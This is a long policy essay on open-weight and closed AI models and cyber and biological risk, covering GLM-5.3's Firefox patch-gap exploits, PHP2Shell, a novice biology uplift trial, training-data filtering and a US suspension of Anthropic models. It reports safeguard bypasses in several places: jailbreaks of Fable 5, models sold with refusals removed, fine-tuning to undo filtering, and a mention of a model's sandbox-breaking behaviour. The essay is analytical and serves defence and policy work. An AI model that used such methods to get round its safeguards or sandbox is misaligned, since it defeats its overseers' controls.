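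The PHP case is much better evidence about what defenders can do with a head start. Calif had a working attack before anyone could download GLM-5.3, but the fix came out 54 days after the weights did. The main obstacle was fixing the bug, not finding it. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) describes how PHP's maintainers had gone back and forth over a fix that wouldn't break other people's software. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

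The first repairs did not cover the 73% of PHP installations that were running unsupported versions when the flaws became public. If installations are spread evenly across websites, that is about half of all websites. Volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý then worked on updates for the older versions. Better models would not have solved this part of the problem, because the owners of those websites had ignored years of ordinary updates.

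Some defenders did well. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on protection about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. Ee and Kraprayoon wanted governments to look for this kind of reach, since one company could shield many websites whose owners had done nothing. Cloudflare then saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and eventually millions.

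The British government took 32 of its services offline, largely as a precaution. For several days, nobody could confirm that an attack had worked. Then Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported that a researcher had recorded a successful attack on a decoy server, and a second expert confirmed it. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) reports that hackers linked to China did the first serious damage, hitting targets in four countries and compromising 24 firewalls, which control traffic into a network. That damage was small compared with the millions of attempts and the number of websites at risk.

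### The patch gap

An experiment at Epoch AI provides more direct evidence about GLM-5.3. Firefox is open-source, so Mozilla's programmers publish a repair in its code before users receive the update. This interval, called the patch gap, is dangerous because attackers can use the published repair to find the flaw while most users still have it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used published repairs to break into all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October.

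In each case, the attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user just visited a web page. GLM-5.3 worked without human help for up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each version cost about $1,000 to attack. The researchers had first spent most of a budget of more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, so an attacker starting from nothing might pay much more than $1,000 for a first success.

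The researchers used GLM-5.3 through several providers, including Z.ai, and described the work as a security exercise. No provider's safeguards stopped them. People who want no refusals at all can buy access to models with the refusals removed. The podcast notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) list two companies that sell it.

Mozilla took part in Glasswing and had early access to a model that it rated as highly as an elite researcher. GLM-5.3 still succeeded against every version of Mozilla's browser that Epoch AI tried, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 serious flaws. Programmers change a browser every week and may add new flaws, so a few months of searching is unlikely to remove them all. But if the head start left a well-resourced participant this exposed, it can't have done much for a hospital outside the program.

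The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, but these failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, after about two weeks of exclusive access, and early results suggested the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

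The experiment also exposes a weakness in programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak. When their participants repair a flaw in open-source code, the repair has to pass through the patch gap. This mattered less when exploiting the gap took considerable time and expertise or access to a restricted model. Once attackers can download a model that can exploit the gap for $1,000, every repair creates a brief risk, and a programme that finds more flaws creates more of these risks.

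Ament and colleagues recommend that defenders shorten the gap by keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship and by moving them out of test versions faster. Firefox and Chrome both release updates weekly. If Mozilla publishes a repair just after a release, an attacker who needs two days to turn it into an attack still has about five days to use that attack before the next release. Epoch AI also reported another flaw that its most recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

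### What the number of flaws can't show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai all report that their models have found large numbers of flaws. These numbers are not a reliable measure of what the head start achieved, and a rise in disclosed flaws does not by itself show that open-weight models are making the internet more dangerous. The number rises when either side gets better at searching, and only defenders normally disclose what they find.

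According to Epoch AI, 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their average for 2025, and 262% more in May. Nobody could yet download a model comparable to Mythos Preview, so the increase is not evidence about the effects of open weights. It may not be strong evidence about Mythos either, because Anthropic had paid for up to $100 million worth of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it.

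Open-weight models also add to the number of flaws found. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. If the projects' owners repair them, the software becomes safer, even though an attacker could have used the same model to find them.

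Public records also miss many flaws. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai took down its public list of the flaws GLM-5.3 had identified and now says it will report later ones through Chinese state databases. Attackers don't report the flaws they discover. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe worries that attackers will use open-weight models to find unknown flaws in private and combine them with other AI tools.

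What matters to a potential victim is the proportion of flaws that defenders have repaired before an attacker finds them. Suppose that defenders have repaired a share f of the flaws an attacker's model is able to find, and that the attacker finds k of them at random. The chance that at least one still works is

1 − fᵏ

If defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws and an attacker finds ten, the chance that at least one is still unrepaired is 65%. If they have repaired 99%, it is about 10%. A report of 10,000 repaired flaws is compatible with either repair rate, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to begin with.

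Real attackers don't search at random, which may help defenders. Calif, Wiz and OpenAI independently found the same flaws in PHP, so similar models may tend to find the same flaws. If so, defenders who search with a model like the attacker's would repair the flaws the attacker was about to find, and f would be higher than their overall effort suggests. But the overlap also makes slow repairs more dangerous, because an attacker is likely to find a flaw soon after the defenders do.

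Better measures would be how long it takes from the discovery of a flaw until most users have the fix, and how many successful attacks use flaws defenders already knew about. PHP fixes were slow to reach most users, but there were fewer successful attacks than many people feared, at least in the first week.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, made the boldest claim against the need for a head start. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he argued that little had changed, although the model was about as capable as Mythos Preview. He added that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In his view, cyberattacks would have increased, but the increase would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. He accused the main critics of open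 weights of predicting something much worse.

Black October followed within weeks. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and collected some of the predictions he had in mind. The table adds two from June. One is by Epoch AI, and the other is a warning, reported by Axios, from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

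| Date in 2026 | Who | What they predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | If such capabilities spread to people not committed to safety, the fallout "could be severe" |
| 9 April | Zvi Mowshowitz | Attackers with Mythos could exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software, and "It would be chaos" |
| 10 April | Rob Wiblin, podcast host | If criminals or hostile states got it, "it would be an actual disaster" |
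| 11 June | Epoch AI | Wide availability would probably mean more successful attacks unless defenders repaired flaws much faster |
| 22 June | Leaders of the Five Eyes | AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months |

Others had expected much less. In April, Marcus quoted a sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped" in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* Wiblin became less certain, and in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put the chance that the capabilities had been overstated at 50/50.

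Epoch AI's prediction has held up best. Its own Firefox experiment showed that the old pace of repair was too slow, and PHP2Shell showed the same outside the laboratory. Wiblin's prediction has held up worst so far, if a disaster means something like the failure of power grids or hospitals. Lambert observed that the chaos had been confined to people who run large digital services, though he thought this could change. News also broke on 29 October of a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but Lambert gave it little weight as evidence because thieves had been robbing such exchanges for years.

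Lambert largely stood by his claim but admitted that he was nervous about it and was no cybersecurity expert. He thought he should have defined "fine", and he was no longer sure it was the right word for a change that would force the whole software industry to work differently, at considerable expense. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe. He still doubted that anyone had shown that public infrastructure would fail, and he took a report that emergency security teams were overworked as a sign that the system was working.

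He also pointed out that a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox experiment, an attacker would still have had to get people to visit the dangerous page. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* makes a related case in an interview with Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta. Experts had predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s, but it had never come, and AI had so far favoured defenders, who used it to repair flaws in bulk and watch their networks. Even so, Saxe considered downloadable models an emergency. He wanted people to stop concentrating on denying attackers the best models, partly because attackers could already get good ones.

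Lambert's evidence can't settle what would have happened in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, because conditions had changed by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. By September, some of the most important software companies had spent almost five months searching their own code with a model of similar ability. A quiet month after that could mean that the danger had been exaggerated or that Glasswing had removed the easiest targets.

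If the head start worked, software from Glasswing's participants should have suffered fewer successful attacks after August than comparable software from companies that were left out. The early evidence is mixed. Chrome, from a participant, withstood an expensive attempt, while Firefox, from another participant, failed six times. Defenders found two serious flaws in PHP in time but repaired them too late.

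## Whether a head start can work in biology

Defending against a new virus takes longer than fixing software. A software company can send one fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and accepted by the public. PHP's small team was slow, yet it released its fixes about eleven weeks after Calif found the flaws. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defenders would need several years "in the best case". His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. The first of those vaccines arrived within a year of the outbreak, but most of the world waited longer.

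### Months of lead, years of defence

The buffer is long enough only if W + min(T, L) > D. Suppose that defenders need three years (D) and that someone publishes an equivalent open-weight model after 4.7 months (L), as Z.ai did for one kind of hacking. The warning (W) must then come at least 2.6 years before any model has the capability. If governments doubled the lag, defenders would still need 2.2 years of warning. The lag in biology may be quite different. The Decoder compares Amodei's figure of years with AISI's estimate of a few months, but AISI measured the lag in hacking.

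Some of the warning time has already passed. In April 2025, more than a year and a half ago, Toner thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Better models might shorten the defenders' work. Toner mentions the argument that a developer's next model could help design vaccines against viruses that someone made with the last one, and thinks this could work to some extent in some cases. But a model can do much less to speed up the clinical trial that follows, because doctors have to wait and see who falls ill.

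Slow defence strengthens the case for the lasting controls that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted. But those controls would have to tighten every year as training gets cheaper, and biology is hard to inspect. In his reply to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Michael O'Hanlon points out that laboratories and computers are harder to control than nuclear arms, which depend on large, distinctive sites. Governments have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons.

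### Defences that work against any model

The alternative is to guard the steps between a model's answer and an outbreak. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, investing in vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and improving outbreak detection. A mask protects its wearer whether the attacker used Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook. Governments can also buy masks before anyone knows which pathogen is coming, so masks could be ready long before a vaccine.

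Screening DNA orders is a kind of structured access, and Shevlane had used it as his model. Its advocates would keep control over the DNA even after losing control of the AI. Screening has the same weakness as control over weights, because a customer refused by one supplier can look for another that doesn't screen.

Amodei and Toner would therefore disagree less if they knew how much an attacker depends on materials that suppliers can control. If widely available materials are enough, as Amodei fears, screening will catch little. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the essays, thinks AI-assisted biological design is most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. Governments can tighten laboratory oversight and border controls on materials without regulating AI models.

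An attacker also needs practical skill. Pan and Cheng quote OpenAI's early finding that GPT-4 could save people time by gathering public but hard-to-find information and explaining it to a non-expert. But someone who understands the instructions may still fail to carry them out in the lab.

### A trial with 153 novices

Most early tests of how much models help people asked only for written plans. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed Anthropic as the only one of seven leading developers to have reported a trial with human participants. DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had reported none. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

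*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant practical experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

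The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption beforehand, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction, core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

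Almost everybody failed, and the models made no detectable difference to the main result. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed an effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with no help, a little harm, or more than a doubling. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The results suggest a modest benefit, most visible in the simplest of the core tasks.

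The participants' habits help explain why the models' effect wasn't larger. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because videos show careful technique. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out. The models often gave wrong answers to questions about genetic sequences, and a novice would struggle to notice these errors. 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

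Whether a factor of 1.4 is small depends on what it multiplies. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a successful attack is 1% a year. Raising it by a factor of 1.4 increases the chance over ten years from about 10% to 13%, and a factor of 2.6 increases it to 23%. We can't determine the factor for a real attack from the trial. The participants worked on separate tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, and didn't have to obtain the materials or put the steps together, so their work may have been easier than an attacker's. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more training in using models, and newer models.

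The researchers used models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers. This makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models. One of the models was OpenAI's o3, which the maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss roughly equalled in SecureBio's biology tests. So the trial gives some idea of what a novice could have done with a model that anyone could download by August 2025. It offers little evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which came out a year later.

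### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic divides chemical and biological danger into two levels. CB-1 covers help with making weapons that already exist. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, describes CB-2 as helping even well-funded expert teams create new weapons that could do more damage than any in history.

Anthropic became cautious about the lower level in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, when it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people who have a basic scientific education. It called its extra protections a precaution. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It considers the help that the weaker Sonnet 5 gives to people who otherwise lack the ability to be limited, though it says it is uncertain. Treating a model as having a capability does not demonstrate that it has it, and these judgements are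 compatible with Hong's result.

CB-2 is harder to judge. Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold in April, according to *CB Threat Models*, because it proposed needlessly complicated plans and couldn't reliably tell workable ideas from unworkable ones. By June, Anthropic was less sure. It still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records that the company had updated its threshold for novel weapons since the previous report, so verdicts from different months may not be directly comparable.

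Anthropic is now also concerned about people with training. It says older models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 couldn't give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous research but newer ones can do far more complex scientific work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Hong's trial didn't test this because it excluded skilled people. A trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and already knows how to handle cells, which removes two of the obstacles that held the novices back.

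Neither these labels nor general test scores show how open-weight models compare with closed ones in biology. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss measured biological capability, but its results are from August 2025. If open-weight models have kept pace in biology as they have elsewhere, some now match closed models that Anthropic treats as CB-1. In that case, the head start for known weapons is over or nearly over, and controlling closed models mainly protects against the higher level.

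Access controls also hinder biologists. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too much harmless work, but it still barred fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% less than its predecessor but still refused most biology research, with Opus 5 answering those requests instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Organisations that need the unrestricted version can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

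A provider can also neglect its own controls. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A company can close such a gap once it finds it, but advocates of structured access should compare open weights with controls as companies actually run them.

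### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer might be able to publish a model's weights safely if the model never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They searched the training documents for terms associated with hazardous biology. In one version, they removed every document that contained at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training set. In another, they used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that this rule would have removed from the final stage of training. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

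The filtered models did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology, which specialists had written as a harmless substitute for questions about weapons themselves. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid a rival safeguard that developers add after training, but it did not undo the filtering.

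Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The paper is more cautious. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker could continue for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle would be finding good training material, and note that the harmless substitute dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000. But Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with more than $1 million for computing alone.

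Filtering also failed when someone gave the model a passage containing the missing information, which it could then use. Adding the rival safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This weakness matters less if the attacker has already found everything important and can read it without the model, but more if the model can explain and combine many passages that the attacker wouldn't have understood.

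It is also unclear whether filtering works for large models. The models in the study weren't competitive with others of their size, and the questions were multiple choice. OpenAI's weaker filtering of the training data for gpt-oss left no obvious gap in the model's knowledge of biology. A very capable model might use general science, which no one would want to remove, to work out some of what its developer filtered out.

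Shevlane had already considered both removing text from the training data and building controls, such as secret keys, into local copies. Such controls restrict access to an ability that the model still has. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group that co-led the study, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people use a model through a service that its developer monitors. Filtering the training data needs no such controls, but it also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers.

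A newer method is meant to avoid that loss. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a separate group of artificial neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject. During training, only the virology module learns from text about virology. The developer can later delete or keep each module, so one training run with four subjects yields 16 possible versions. A company could combine open release with structured access by publishing the weights without the virology module and offering the full model to vetted laboratories through a service.

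In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and deleting it made a bigger difference in larger models. But the researchers measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Any such method also protects the public only if the other developers who publish capable models adopt it, because an attacker will choose a model that still has the knowledge.

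### Evidence that would change the argument

The most useful experiment would be a larger version of Hong's trial that used 2026 models, included some participants trained in biology, and added a third group using the best open-weight model without its safeguards. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. This estimate uses a standard approximation and assumes the same kind of one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used. The trial would be expensive, but it would cost far less than a vaccine programme.

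| Result | What it would mean for control over weights |
|---|---|
| Neither kind of model helps much | Withholding weights prevents little, and critics of the extreme-risk argument gain support |
| Only closed models help substantially | Control is doing useful work, for as long as the lag lasts |
| Both help substantially | Control over closed models comes too late for this capability, and defence is urgent |

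People who would rely on screening and stockpiles also need evidence. Investigators could place disguised test orders with DNA suppliers and count how many were filled. If suppliers in most countries caught nearly all of them, there would be much less reason to share Amodei's fear about widely available materials. If many were filled, Toner's defences would need more time than the present lag allows, and the argument for keeping the most dangerous biological capabilities behind a service would be stronger.

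Filtering would succeed if a large, useful model still lacked the filtered knowledge after well-funded specialists fine-tuned it and gave it access to scientific papers. That would weaken the argument from biological risk for keeping such a model's weights private.

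## Who holds the power to withdraw access

A provider that can cut off someone suspected of weapons research can also cut off a hospital or a university, and a government can order it to. Shevlane anticipated part of this objection in 2022, writing that an "obvious criticism" of structured access was that it centralises power in the hands of AI developers. They might make bad decisions about who should get which capabilities, especially if they were also selling the service, and there might be no way to hold them to account.

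### A freedom without a say

Shevlane answers partly with a distinction between freedoms and powers, which he borrows from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it. He also doubts that free access mainly helps the weak, because selling handcuffs to everyone doesn't spread the power to arrest people, and an employee can't turn the company's surveillance system on the boss.

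Shevlane's argument is a good reply to people who call open weights democratic, and Seger and colleagues later made a similar point about Llama 2. It is less convincing to someone who fears losing access. People who hold a copy of a model have no say over other users, but they are also free of the developer's control. In practice, their position is similar to what Hohfeld called an "immunity", which means that somebody else lacks the power to change one's legal position. Shevlane does not address this protection.

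Shevlane also argues that governments or independent bodies could make decisions about access instead of developers. Governments already forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and they could similarly set standards for which capabilities developers offer, in what form and to whom. They could also require developers to let outside researchers study their models. Shevlane adds that structured access could restrain the powerful if developers refused to serve governments that wanted AI for political repression.

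In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon. The government then declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to PPC Land. Anthropic kept its restrictions, but it had to sue for protection from the government, and in March a judge blocked the designation.

The public rules Shevlane wanted had barely begun to appear in the United States by the summer of 2026. Axios reported in July that American models still faced no detailed safety standards. Anthropic had supported a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. A presidential order of 2 June told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme. According to S&P Global (2026), developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release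 and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The government used a much stronger power ten days after the order.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

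On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Department of Commerce. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026).

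Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | A set of American organisations approved by the government |
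| 1 July | The general public | The approved organisations, while Anthropic sought to restore access for other partners |

The legal restrictions ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5's users regained access a day later. Lutnick withdrew the controls in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. In the original letter he had named military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

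Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration.

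Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so if Anthropic's tests were sound, the government had shut down a service over something people could also do with a free download. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and its tests covered only what Amazon had reported. They don't rule out that someone with a better method could have got more out of Fable 5.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, and computing power for the government's own research.

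### Decisions by private letter

Shevlane had expected public authorities to make a developer's decisions more accountable. In June, a public authority overruled a developer, but it acted through a private letter to one company and had no published standard for when it would overrule developers.

The legal basis was also new. In guidance issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, although Lutnick had written his letter as if the department already had that power. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

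Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his legal authority, his technical evaluations and his criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, answered some of these questions at a hearing in July. He said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

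OpenAI had already cooperated by releasing GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. OpenAI called this a short-term step taken at the government's request. A company left off the list was in much the same position as one under a formal ban, but it had no order to challenge in court.

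Anthropic agrees with Shevlane that the remedy is public rules. It wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has started drafting a way to score "jailbreaks", techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

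The first of these criteria is a test of marginal risk, much like the one Kapoor and colleagues proposed for open weights. Amazon's technique would score low because weaker models could do the same work. As open-weight models improve, more jailbreaks of closed models will score low for the same reason, and a government that followed the scheme would have fewer grounds for shutting a service down. That would protect customers from arbitrary orders, but it would also make the power to withdraw a model less important.

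In November, the Commerce Department published a general rule on chips and remote access to computing power, but it did not set the standards for access to models that Anthropic and the members of Congress had asked for. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule formally removed the Biden administration's export control on some model weights, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce.

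### Recall and dependence

For advocates of structured access, the suspension showed that access to a model could be revoked. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after releasing it, added a safety filter and put it back on sale. If it had published the model's weights on 9 June, neither the withdrawal nor the new filter would have affected the copies people had already downloaded.

The suspension is weaker evidence that withdrawal prevents harm, because Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, and attackers could have used other models for what Amazon found. Shevlane had described a provider that could give different users different access, but in practice Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners quickly enough to obey the order, so it cut off the defenders as well. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)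 reports that losing the models hurt the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

Other countries had begun to worry about their dependence on American models before the order. In May, Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East observed that Anthropic had not publicly named any company from outside the United States as a member of Project Glasswing. The White House had also blocked Anthropic's plan to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. Germany's central bank called for European access to Mythos. A minister in Singapore told parliament that his government had no direct access and should not assume it would always get new models early. Switzerland's financial regulator feared instead that uncontrolled access to such models would threaten the financial system.

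Yadav thinks Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, so a country can reduce its dependence without matching the American frontier. He advises governments to make sure they can always switch to another model. Developers who had built products on Fable 5 told The Information that its suspension had hurt them and that they were becoming more interested in open models. Price was another reason for their interest.

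A bank or a hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever Anthropic or the US government decides. Hugging Face's investigators were glad to have the same independence in July. But a copy guarantees only the abilities the model already has. To get a better model, its owner depends on someone publishing one, and Meta's move to a closed model shows that a developer can stop doing so. That may not matter to a bank that uses a model to summarise contracts, but it would matter to a security team facing attackers with newer models.

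The owner of an open-weight model also needs chips to run it. The American rule of November introduced licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore may therefore need Washington's permission to buy the hardware to run a large open-weight model, as well as to use the best closed one. The chips it already owns will keep working, so it has more time to plan for a shortage of new ones than for a service that stops on a Friday evening.

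Yadav does not think open weights give a country full independence, because without the training data and methods, users can't rule out hidden biases or deliberately planted weaknesses. He describes the choice as one between "two kinds of dependencies". He also expects American trade and security agencies to pressure countries that widely adopt Chinese models.

James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls the June suspension a preview of how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip in trade disputes. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he welcomes open weights because people can run them privately, but he wants developers to release the training data and code too. He argues that if "open" means only "downloadable", the world has replaced one group of closed laboratories with another. Without the data and code, researchers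 can't study, for example, how training shaped a model's cultural assumptions.

Landay's standard is much harder to reconcile with safety controls than open weights alone, because training data and code would help others rebuild a model without its restrictions. He wants universities to build leading models, which would make them less dependent on companies, but they would first need the money and chips.

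Governments can also restrict the use of open-weight models, even though they can't recall them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. A university that obeyed a ban on these models would have to stop using them, even if it had already downloaded the files. Open weights therefore give law-abiding users strong protection against a supplier withdrawing access, but much less against a ban by their own government.

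### The charge of protecting revenue

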